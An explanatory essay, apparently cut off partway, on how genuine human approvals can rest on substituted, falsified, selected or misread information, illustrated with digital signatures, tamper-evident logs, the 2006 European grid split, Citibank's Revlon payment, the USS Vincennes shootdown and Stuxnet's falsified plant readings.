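# Genuine human approvals of actions based on manipulated or selected information

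## What does a genuine approval prove, and what does it leave open?

Many important actions can go ahead only with the consent of a particular person, the approver. For example, a bank releases a large transfer once an authorised employee approves it, and a grid company disconnects a major power line once the responsible official agrees. Approvers can rarely check the facts themselves, so they depend on an information supplier, meaning the person, organisation or system that determines what they see.

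An approval can be genuine, meaning that the right person knowingly gave it, and still rest on a mistake about what the action is or about the facts that seem to justify it. In 1988, the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes gave a real order to fire on what he took for a hostile fighter, but the aircraft was an Iranian airliner. Operators of an Iranian enrichment plant saw normal readings while the Stuxnet malware was damaging their centrifuges. This problem matters most where states or firms promise one another that a human will decide, because each side will then ask for proof that a human approved. The strongest such proof that a computer can produce is a digital signature.

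### Signatures and hashes

A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from some data and the signer's private key, which is kept secret. The signer also has a linked public key, which anyone may have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure for federal agencies. In most of the approved methods, the computer first runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, someone hashes the data again and runs a second calculation on the new hash, the signature and the public key. If the calculation succeeds, the signature matches that data.

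The hash ties the signature to the exact wording. NIST calls a hash function secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. With such a function, any change to a message will almost certainly change its hash. If someone changes "line 4" to "line 7" in an order after the official has signed it, the new hash doesn't match the old signature and the check fails.

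Checking a signature mathematically does not by itself show who signed. NIST points out that anyone with a working pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The verifier therefore also needs assurance of who owns the public key and that the owner holds the matching private key. Assurance of ownership usually comes from a certificate, in which a trusted authority ties the key to a named owner. With both assurances, NIST takes a valid signature to mean that the owner signed the message. This inference holds only while the private key stays secret and the underlying mathematical problems stay hard to solve, and NIST warns that the algorithms in its standard are not expected to resist a large quantum computer.

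The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000) that "signed" is the wrong word for what a person does with a digital signature. He had signed thousands of documents without ever doing the calculation himself: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." The mathematics, he argued, proves that a private key was present in a computer when the signature was calculated. It is much harder to infer that the key's owner intended to sign that particular document than that she entered the key, because a rogue program could display one message and sign another. Keeping the key in a secure module would not help, since the module still relies on the untrusted computer for its input and output. Schneier thought the remedy was a small trusted device with its own screen and keyboard, but he saw problems with that too, because displaying a complicated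 document takes complicated software.

The comparison slightly overstates what ink signatures prove. People sign paper contracts unread every day, and a name on the last page is poor evidence that the signer understood the earlier ones. But a pen does at least mark the sheet in front of the signer, while a computer doesn't guarantee that the data it signs is the data on the screen. Schneier's objection therefore undermines the idea that a digital signature shows what the signer saw or meant, but not the narrower claim that this key signed exactly this data.

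### How a log can reveal later changes

A signature protects the wording of one document, but it does not stop anyone from quietly deleting that document or producing a different one signed with the same key. Organisations keep logs for this reason. In a tamper-evident log, an auditor can detect later changes or deletions. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes one designed on the assumption that nobody can trust the log's keeper. Each time the keeper adds an entry, it must sign and publish a short code that depends on every entry so far.

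The code comes from a tree of hashes, which Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains with a log of four records. The computer hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together to get the top hash. Modifying record 3 changes its hash, which changes the hash of its pair and therefore the top hash. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the keeper has to supply only the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with those two hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the published top hash.

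The log can also grow without letting its keeper rewrite earlier records. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies a log for the certificates that identify websites, and gives an example in which four records become seven. An auditor who has kept the old top hash needs just one more hash, covering records 5 to 7. If hashing the two together gives the new top hash, the first four records have not changed. Crosby and Wallach could prove that one event was in a log of 80 million using about 3 kilobytes of data, where an older design, a simple chain of hashes, might need 800 megabytes.

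None of this prevents tampering, and it detects tampering only if somebody checks. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest keeper might also show different versions of the log to different people. Auditors therefore have to compare the top hashes they have received. The tree of hashes also doesn't test whether an entry was true when it was added. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious contributor "could insert garbage". The log would then preserve it unchanged. An input record, which is a stored record of what the approver was shown before deciding, would have the same limit if it were kept in such a log.

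### From the facts to the signed action

In an invented case, a regional grid company requires an official's digital signature before anyone disconnects a major line. On a hot afternoon, the official sees a request to shut down line 4 because its conductors have reached 104 °C, above their limit of 90 °C. Overheated conductors sag, and a sagging line can touch a tree and start a fire. She reads the request, agrees with it and signs.

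Her signature comes at the end of a chain:

- the facts, here the real temperature of line 4 and the state of the lines around it
- the data that sensors and people record about those facts
- the selection of some of that data to go into the request
- the display that presents the selection to her
- her understanding of what she reads
- the signed action, meaning the exact order to which her key is applied.

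The verifier's calculation checks only the last item. If everything before it is sound, she has made a good decision, but the chain can fail in at least four ways while the signature remains valid.

Suppose first that her screen shows an order to shut down line 4 while the data passing to her key is an order to shut down line 7, which supplies a city. This is substitution, in which the approver sees one action and her approval attaches to another. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* ("what you see is what you sign"), by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, explains that this is possible because a signer never sees the bits that make up a document, only one of their possible presentations. The paper separates two requirements. The display and the signing device must receive the same string of bits, and those bits must mean the same thing to everyone who reads them. What the signer's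 system presents must therefore be equivalent in meaning to what every verifier's system presents, on any machine, at any time after the signing. The two presentations need not look identical, just as a poor fax of an order is still the same order.

A company could meet both requirements in full and still mislead its official. In a case of falsification, the chain breaks between the facts and the data. The official signs the same action she sees on her screen, but a fact offered in its support is false. Line 4 is at 65 °C, but somebody has altered the reading to 104. The false figure means the same thing on every screen, so it would pass the test that Lioy and colleagues propose.

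Selection is harder to identify because every item in the request may be true, so checking each statement separately would not expose it. Suppose line 4 did reach 104 °C, for four minutes at ten past two. The wind has since cooled it to 80 °C, and line 5, which would have to take over the load, is already close to its limit. The request gives the peak temperature and a photograph of a fire that a sagging line once caused, but omits the cooling and line 5. Every briefing leaves things out, and an official who received every sensor reading in the region would be no better off. Selection becomes a problem when someone chooses, orders or frames the material to favour one decision.

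In a misreading, the underlying data are correct, but they are misreported to the official or she misunderstands them. Suppose the sensors show 80 °C, and a forecasting program has calculated that the line could reach 104 °C by six o'clock if demand keeps rising. A duty engineer in a hurry, or an automated summary, shortens this to "line 4 at 104 °C". Or the display shows a harmless 40 °C as 104 °F, and she takes it for a dangerous 104 °C. The distinction between misreading and falsification depends partly on intent. An engineer who writes 104 knowing that the sensor shows 80, rather than by misreading the forecast, has falsified the case.

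Substitution, falsification, selection and misreading all differ from a forged signature or a stolen key. A forger doesn't have the key, so verification should expose the forgery. A thief who has the key can produce a signature that verifies, but the official herself has approved nothing. After a substitution, she has approved a shutdown, but a different one. After falsification, selection or misreading, she has approved exactly this shutdown, on grounds that were wrong or incomplete. Stronger protection for her key would not have prevented any of these four problems, because she was the one using it.

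Each type of error also requires different evidence to expose it. To detect substitution, an investigator needs the signed data and a reliable account of what the screen displayed. Detecting falsification requires another measurement of the line's temperature, and detecting selection requires the material that the request left out. To find a misreading, the investigator has to compare the original data with the message the official received and with her understanding of it.

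### Errors without an adversary

None of these breaks requires a saboteur. A faulty sensor can supply a false temperature just as a tampered one can. The newsletter in which Schneier published his essay also passed on press reports of a power cut at an English hospital. According to one account, the standby generators would not start because the controlling computer had recorded them as already running.

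A real line shutdown went wrong in this way on 4 November 2006. The German grid operator E.ON Netz had arranged to switch off a 380-kilovolt line between Diele and Conneforde early the next morning, and the neighbouring operators RWE and TenneT had prepared for it. Then a shipyard asked for the disconnection three hours sooner. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) from UCTE, the association of European grid operators, E.ON told its neighbours about the change very late, and nobody properly checked whether the system would be secure. A timeline from EPRG (2024), an energy policy group at Cambridge, adds that E.ON had not corrected the congestion forecast sent to other operators. At 9.30 pm, E.ON concluded from experience that the shutdown would be safe, and it switched the line off eight minutes later. It had not run the standard calculation of whether the grid could survive losing one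 more component, and later analysis showed that the grid could not.

Its dispatchers also did not know that another heavily loaded line, between their grid and RWE's, had different protection settings at its two ends. Shortly after ten o'clock, lines began to disconnect automatically. The European grid broke into three areas, as the regulators' group ERGEG reported, and more than 15 million households lost power. UCTE (2007) ruled out both extreme weather and technical faults as the cause. Nobody had lied to the dispatchers or selected what they saw, but the information about the protection settings did not reach them, which has much the same effect as selection.

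An interface can also mislead several people at once. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $7.8 million in interest and keep about $894 million of loan principal inside the bank. Its payment software sent every payment outside the bank unless staff overrode that default, according to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, a memo by the law firm Cadwalader. The bank required three people to handle such a payment. In Armstrong Teasdale's account, *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, a "maker" entered the details, a "checker" verified them and an "approver" gave the final review.

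According to BTW Media, all three staff members believed that selecting one field would send the principal to an internal account, but the operating instructions required selecting three. The last on-screen warning didn't show the total or indicate that principal would leave the bank, and $893,944,008.52 of it went out to 315 lender accounts. This was mainly a misreading, since the staff misjudged what the settings would do, though a warning that omits both the amount and the destination comes close to substitution. The extra reviewers added little protection because they shared the maker's mistaken belief about how the software worked.

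## What was the captain told before the USS Vincennes fired?

Like the Citibank staff, the crew of the USS Vincennes shared a mistaken belief, in their case about an aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the ship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers was the approver, since the missiles launched only after he turned a firing key. His information supplier was the ship's combat information center, where the crew tracked nearby aircraft using Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles.

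In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements to his report. They disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Times below are Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

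### The fight with the gunboats

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting tankers. That morning, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At about 9.45, the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one of the boats had fired at it. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, the boat had fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter. Captain Rogers then took his ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders.

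The Vincennes opened fire on the boats at 10.13 and stopped at 10.33, so the airliner's whole flight took place during the battle. At 10.20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on target, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. Rogers kept his display on the boats, which he considered the more urgent threat, and relied on an air-defence adviser at his left to tell him about aircraft.

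### From take-off to impact

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military, at 10.17 on a short flight to Dubai. It was 27 minutes late. The aircraft carried a transponder, a radio that responds to radar signals with a code, and the control tower had given it the civilian code 6760. The table lists the data from the ship's tapes, as Fogarty reports them, alongside events in the combat information center.

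| Time | Recorded position of the airliner | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 miles away | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10.18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10.19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10.20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 fighter with a military code, and another crew member puts the label "F-14" on the large screens |
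| 10.21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-defence adviser tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 10.22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire. Some of the crew later recall reports of descent from about this point |
| 10.23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | A crew member begins to report that the aircraft is losing height |
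| 10.24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers has turned the key, and two missiles leave the ship |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship, and killed everyone on board. The radar had first detected the aircraft seven minutes and eight seconds earlier, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for roughly half that time.

The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had agreed to the plan on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. But he had no usable live data link to the Vincennes and could not check what the aircraft was, so his approval relied on the ship's reports.

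According to Crist's endorsement, by the time Rogers decided to fire, the crew had told him that the aircraft was not answering warnings, was not behaving like an airliner, and had sent a transponder reply that pointed to an Iranian military aircraft. They had also told him that it was descending, speeding up and closing on the ship, which Crist considered the most important of these reports.

Some of this was true. The aircraft was closing, and nobody had answered the warnings. It had also gained speed during its climb, from 232 knots at 44 miles to 371 at 16 miles, although its speed then levelled off at about 380. Rogers also knew that it was off the centre line of its airway, but the tapes put it 3.37 miles to the west, well inside the 20-mile-wide airway. The reports of a military code and a descent were wrong. The tapes recorded only code 6760 from the aircraft and showed no loss of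 height before the missiles struck.

### How the crew came to see an F-14

Any aircraft's transponder can reply in Mode III, but Mode II is military, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using Mode II with the code 1100. The identification supervisor could query transponders with a device that accepted replies only from a chosen area, called the gate, which did not move with the aircraft. Fogarty found that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas.

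The weather probably also contributed to the mistake. Layers of air above the sea were bending radio waves along the surface, an effect called ducting, which let the ship pick up signals from unusually far away. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the query, and the supervisor would have taken its reply for the airliner's. Fogarty never identified that aircraft, but he thought it could have been a fighter or a C-130 transport.

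The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. But the supervisor had already announced a possible F-14 on a voice channel that much of the room was using. The screens in front of the captain now showed that label, based on a reply the supervisor had seen briefly on one device.

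Crowe did not think this error was critical. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could also have used Mode III, or no mode at all, as Iranian F-4s had done in April. That is a fair point about the code alone, but Fogarty also thought the report had convinced the supervisor and the coordinator that they were watching an F-14. He traced later mistakes to that belief.

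The airline timetable, which listed Flight 655 for 9.50, could have corrected them. The supervisor checked it a minute after the radar picked up the aircraft, but accounts differ on why this didn't help. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, says the supervisor ruled out the flight because it was 27 minutes late. Cox says the supervisor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark and Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones. Fogarty records only that the supervisor looked at the timetable.

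The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American forces in April 1988. Commanders had since warned the Vincennes that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports indicated a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Of the 150 radio challenges that American ships in the region had issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

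Because of that expectation, the crew took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. Fogarty counted nine warnings on the two distress frequencies, and Cox counts ten. The crew addressed some to an "unknown aircraft" and others to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The warnings gave a course and speed but not the transponder code, which would have shown the pilot that they were meant for him. Fogarty judged such warnings ambiguous. He thought the pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Even if he was, he had little reason to answer a call to an F-14 while flying an airliner along its normal route.

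### Why nobody corrected the altitude

The Aegis computer had the correct altitude throughout, but the four large screens in front of the senior officers showed a flat map and could not display altitude in real time. To find an aircraft's altitude, someone had to select the aircraft and read a number on a smaller display at his own console. To see whether it was climbing, he had to compare that number with an earlier one.

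Reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator. Once the aircraft was within about 15 miles, he called out updates whenever the voice channel was free, and towards the end he was shouting. Crist pointed out that the coordinator's own display must have shown the aircraft climbing. The air-defence adviser had the same altitude reading available on the console in front of him, but did not check it before telling Rogers, as a fact, that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about the men who had reported the descent. Rogers did not normally check altitude on his own display, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

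Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer from the usual post to the seat beside him, and filled that post with someone much less experienced. Crist concluded that this removed a double check on the operators' reports. Fogarty added that the officer beside Rogers also had to handle radio reports to higher command, which left him less able to assess the aircraft for himself.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. A more ordinary explanation, also in his report, is that the coordinator may have been calling out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on his display.

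Some details fit that explanation well. Crist says the coordinator reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, which listeners would hear if they mistook "eleven, ten, nine" miles for altitudes in thousands of feet. The coordinator himself remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because nobody can replay what he said.

The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and its crew had better information. Two of them identified it as a regular flight carrying pilgrims. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The ship's captain, David Carlson, also judged that the aircraft was no threat. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its crew had better information.

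### The two track numbers

Rogers later offered another explanation for the reports of descent. Ships shared radar contacts over a data link, and each contact had a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides entered the same aircraft as 4131. The Aegis computer automatically matched the two entries and kept 4131, which freed 4474 for another aircraft, but it did not alert the operators.

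In interviews with Dotterway, Rogers said he had not known that the airliner's number had changed from 4474. When the airliner was 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By then, another American ship had given that number to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship had brought the number back into the Vincennes's data link. An operator typed in 4474 instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, which would have been true of the A-6.

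Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. At 10.22, an operator at another console on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. The tapes show an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. This cannot have been the airliner, which was less than 30 miles away at about 360 knots. The operator was therefore looking at the wrong aircraft in the minute when Rogers says he asked his question. But the tapes do not show whether the operator said anything, and a single altitude reading cannot show whether the aircraft was descending.

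Fogarty found that no second aircraft had shared the number 4131, so tracks had not crossed on the data link. This does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474. Fogarty's published opinions do not discuss that reuse. Fogarty also concluded that the altitudes passed to the captain on the main voice channel were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, whereas Rogers recalled a false answer at 20 miles.

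Dotterway tried to settle the matter statistically by comparing 15 altitude readings from the tapes with 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. The tape readings rose steadily, apart from the one for track 4474. The remembered altitudes mostly agreed with them until about 10.22 and then fell. She removed the recollections that were close to the tapes and two that fitted neither pattern. The remaining nine showed a clear descent, with a correlation of −0.84 between altitude and time. Adding the reading for 4474 strengthened the correlation to −0.90. She concluded that eight crew members had probably been seeing data from the A-6, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

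Her test is weaker than those numbers suggest. She removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes, so the pattern that remained was bound to disagree with them. One of the remaining figures is 12,000 feet and the other eight are between 5,500 and 7,800, so much of the descent depends on a single figure. Some of the low figures may also come from after the missiles hit. Four of them are 7,700 or 7,800 feet, and the tapes show the airliner passing 7,800 feet about half a minute after the hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty thought that one of the crew had remembered this later altitude as an earlier one, and others may have done the same.

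The timing is also a problem for the theory that the reused track number caused the reports of a descent. Track 4474 dropped out of the system by about 10:23:45, forty seconds after the operator selected it. According to Crowe, the airliner was then 15 miles away, and the coordinator began reporting a descent shortly afterwards. The coordinator also remembered noticing the change to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. The reuse of the number could explain one wrong answer to Rogers, which might have led others to expect a dive, but it does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting one.

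Later accounts have not resolved this. Cox presents the track-number explanation as fact, but his listed sources are Fogarty's report and a 2012 history, so he does not test it further. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the swapped numbers as "one possible explanation".

### What the tapes settled

A courier took the tapes off the ship two days after the shootdown, and Navy analysts copied almost all the data. The tapes established the airliner's course, speed, altitude and transponder code. Testimony from the Sides supported the evidence that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The tapes also showed which buttons many of the operators pressed and what information was available on their displays.

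Investigators could not establish what the three people closest to the decision had selected on their consoles. These were Rogers, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's fighting. Fogarty reports that analysts could not extract data from the display system the three used. The tapes also did not contain the Mode II reply, so the only evidence for it is what crew members said they saw.

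Above all, the crew's spoken reports were missing. Dotterway states, on Rogers's word, that nobody had recorded the internal voice channels. The investigators had to rebuild the conversation from witnesses' memories and fit it to the times on the tapes. A British warship, HMS Beaver, did record the Vincennes's warnings on the civilian distress frequency, and a Navy camera team filmed aboard the cruiser. Cox says the footage shows cheering, shouting and considerable confusion, but he does not use it to establish who told Rogers what.

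This gap makes it hard to say how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone led Rogers to fire. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis system. The timing gives Crist's view some support. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, then decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of the first report of descent that Crowe accepts. But the aircraft was also nearing the point where he would have had no time to defend the ship, and the tapes cannot show how much each pressure affected his decision.

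### Criticism of the inquiry

Before the investigation, Crowe had given the public an account much like the crew's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The ship's report on the day of the shootdown contained several of the same errors, including the claims that the aircraft was descending at 7,800 feet and transmitting the military code.

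According to Cox, the Navy also initially removed passages from the published report showing that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Crowe had publicly said the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The omission affects who is to blame. In his endorsement, Crowe argued that Iran had started the surface fight and was mainly responsible for the deaths. Cox reports that some naval officers, including captains of other ships at the scene, thought Rogers's own aggressiveness had put him in that position. Cox still considers Fogarty's account of the event accurate.

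The inquiry was not independent, because Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and American forces in the Gulf answered to that command. His formal hearings lasted seven days and closed before the medical team arrived. He did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which only Iran could readily supply. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, investigated separately. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) records that the airliner's crew was properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly.

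Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no discipline for anyone. But Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to ensure his reports were accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named the adviser as Commander Lustig. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised to change how Aegis displayed critical information. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

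### What kind of error this was

The shootdown was mainly a case of misreading. It was not falsification, because nobody had altered the radar data and there is no evidence that anyone on the ship knowingly made a false report. It was not substitution either, because the missiles hit the aircraft Rogers meant to hit. If his account of the track numbers is right, he asked about one aircraft and got an answer about another, which would have given him false grounds for firing but would not have changed the target.

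Some of what happened had the same effect as selecting information for Rogers, although nobody intended it. The large screens didn't show altitude, and Carlson's assessment never reached the Vincennes. Rogers did hear that the aircraft might be an airliner, but only once, among repeated reports that it was an F-14.

Correct data in a system therefore do not guarantee that the person making the decision is correctly informed. A perfect copy of the Aegis data would have shown Rogers a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but he acted on what his crew told him, which the tapes did not record.

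## How did Stuxnet make a plant under attack look normal?

On the Vincennes, the crew passed on wrong reports even though the computer held correct data. At Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, attackers set out to falsify the data before it reached anyone's screen. They used Stuxnet, malware that could take over the plant's industrial controllers. An early version was in circulation by November 2007, and antivirus researchers discovered a later one in 2010. The United States and Israel developed Stuxnet, according to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which relied on participants in the programme.

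Most of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from its code. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, reconstructed two attacks from the code and Iranian television footage of the Natanz plant. The code shows what the attackers intended, but not how much of it happened there.

### From sensor to screen

Natanz enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in IR-1 centrifuges. Pipes linked 164 centrifuges into a cascade with 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, the feed stage, and left at the two ends. The IR-1 was an old, unreliable design, so Iran added a protection system that kept a cascade running when individual centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three valves that could cut it off from the others. Each stage had a pressure sensor and an exhaust valve that released excess gas into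 dump tanks.

A sensor turned pressure into an electrical signal, and a controller, which is a small industrial computer with no screen or keyboard, stored the reading in its memory. The controller's program opened or closed valves based on the stored readings. Monitoring software in the control room copied values from the same memory, displayed them to the operators and used them for any alarms. Malware that controlled this memory could therefore give false readings to the control program, the alarms and the operators at once.

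The plant had no internet connection, but engineers programmed the controllers from laptops. Langner thinks contractors unwittingly carried the malware into the plant on such laptops or on USB sticks.

### The overpressure attack

The earlier attack targeted the protection system's controllers, each of which handled up to six cascades. Once installed, the attack code sat between the legitimate control program and the sensors and valves. Most of the time it simply passed signals in both directions, and the plant worked as usual.

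The code then waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues), the security company Symantec's study of the earliest known version, lists the conditions the code checked. For example, certain valves had to stay in the same position for 300 readings in a row, and most pressures had to be in the expected range. At least one cascade also had to have run for more than 35 days, or all the cascades for a combined total of more than 297 days.

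Next, the code recorded sensor values once per second for 21 seconds. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop to the legitimate control program, which kept running as if they were live. The same values would have reached the control-room screens and any automatic alarms. The control program could still send commands to the valves, but those commands had no effect.

Meanwhile, the code closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each targeted cascade. It shut off every centrifuge at the two ends, where gas would normally leave, and none in the feed stage, where gas kept coming in. Pressure then rose in the centrifuges still open. The code moved on to its final steps when the pressure near the feed stage passed five times the expected value, or after about two hours. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) calculates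 that a fivefold rise would bring the gas at the rotor wall close to solidifying. An uneven solid layer could unbalance a rotor and destroy the centrifuge.

The exhaust valves should have prevented this by releasing gas. Separate pressure controllers operated them, one for each stage. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the malware recalibrated the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal and keep the valves shut. In Langner's view, Symantec's analysis largely matches his own, except that Symantec took some of the valves for shut-offs between stages, while he thought the first fifteen were the exhaust valves.

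Langner doubts that the attackers wanted a spectacular failure. The code monitored the pressure and the condition of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before causing one. Destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause, whereas extra stress on the rotors would make them fail early, and those failures would look like more of the plant's usual trouble.

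### The rotor-speed attack

In 2009 the attackers turned to the system that drove the rotors. Each cascade had a smaller controller that set the speed through frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies for the motors. The malware raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) to 84,600 rpm in a fifteen-minute attack. About a month later, it ordered the rotors down to 120 rpm and then back up, over fifty minutes. The higher speed pressed the gas harder against the rotor wall. Slowing down and speeding up took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

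The malware ordered these speeds, but the rotors may not have reached them. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* lists the ordered frequencies as 1,410 and 2 hertz, which correspond to Langner's 84,600 and 120 rpm. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought that the first attack probably ended before the rotors reached full speed, though they might have broken anyway. In the second attack, the rotors might have slowed by less than 200 hertz, or 12,000 rpm.

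This attack needed a much simpler disguise. While it ran, it suspended the legitimate control program, which normally copied the current speed from the frequency converters into the controller's memory. The memory stopped updating, so monitoring software would have kept reading the speeds from just before the attack. Operators would have expected an unchanging speed, because a rotor normally spins at a constant rate, whereas a pressure reading that never moved might have looked odd. Langner could not establish whether operators had a display of rotor speeds. The Siemens monitoring software that the attack code looked for does not appear in the control-room footage.

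### Which attack replayed old readings

According to Langner, the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that it replayed recorded readings while it changed the rotor speeds. His own TED talk featured the replay, and Hagerott (2014) notes in *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers* that the talk did not make clear that there were two attacks.

The mistake is understandable, because the version discovered in 2010 contained code for both attacks. Langner at first assumed that they ran together. Symantec found that version's overpressure code incomplete and concluded that it never ran. Langner (2011) thought the missing part might have come from the plant's own software. The older version, which Symantec analysed in 2013, contained the complete code and showed that the overpressure attack had come first. By then Langner agreed that the later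 version no longer ran the overpressure attack.

Sources disagree about whether the speed attack replayed recorded data. Symantec's dossier says that Stuxnet recorded the normal motor frequencies and fed them to the monitoring software during that attack. The journalist Kim Zetter gave a similar account to Congress in 2025, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026). Langner says that the speed attack replayed nothing, since the frozen values were enough. Under either explanation, the screen would have shown normal speeds. Langner and Symantec both find the famous 21-second loop of recorded sensor values only in the code for the earlier overpressure attack. Zetter also told Congress that the overpressure attack replayed data recorded over 30 days, but the code waited for about that long and recorded for only 21 seconds.

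### How much damage Stuxnet did

The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who used reports by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors to estimate that Iran had replaced that many in late 2009 or early 2010. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in section A26 of the plant were enriching uranium. By November, only six were. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades, a total of 1,804 centrifuges.

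Ordinary breakage does not easily explain a loss of 1,000 centrifuges within a few months. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. The frequencies in the code also fit the IR-1. After the slowdown, the malware ordered the motors back to 1,064 hertz, which an official had given as the IR-1's nominal frequency two years before Stuxnet's discovery. At 1,410 hertz, the rotor wall would move at close to the highest speed its aluminium could withstand.

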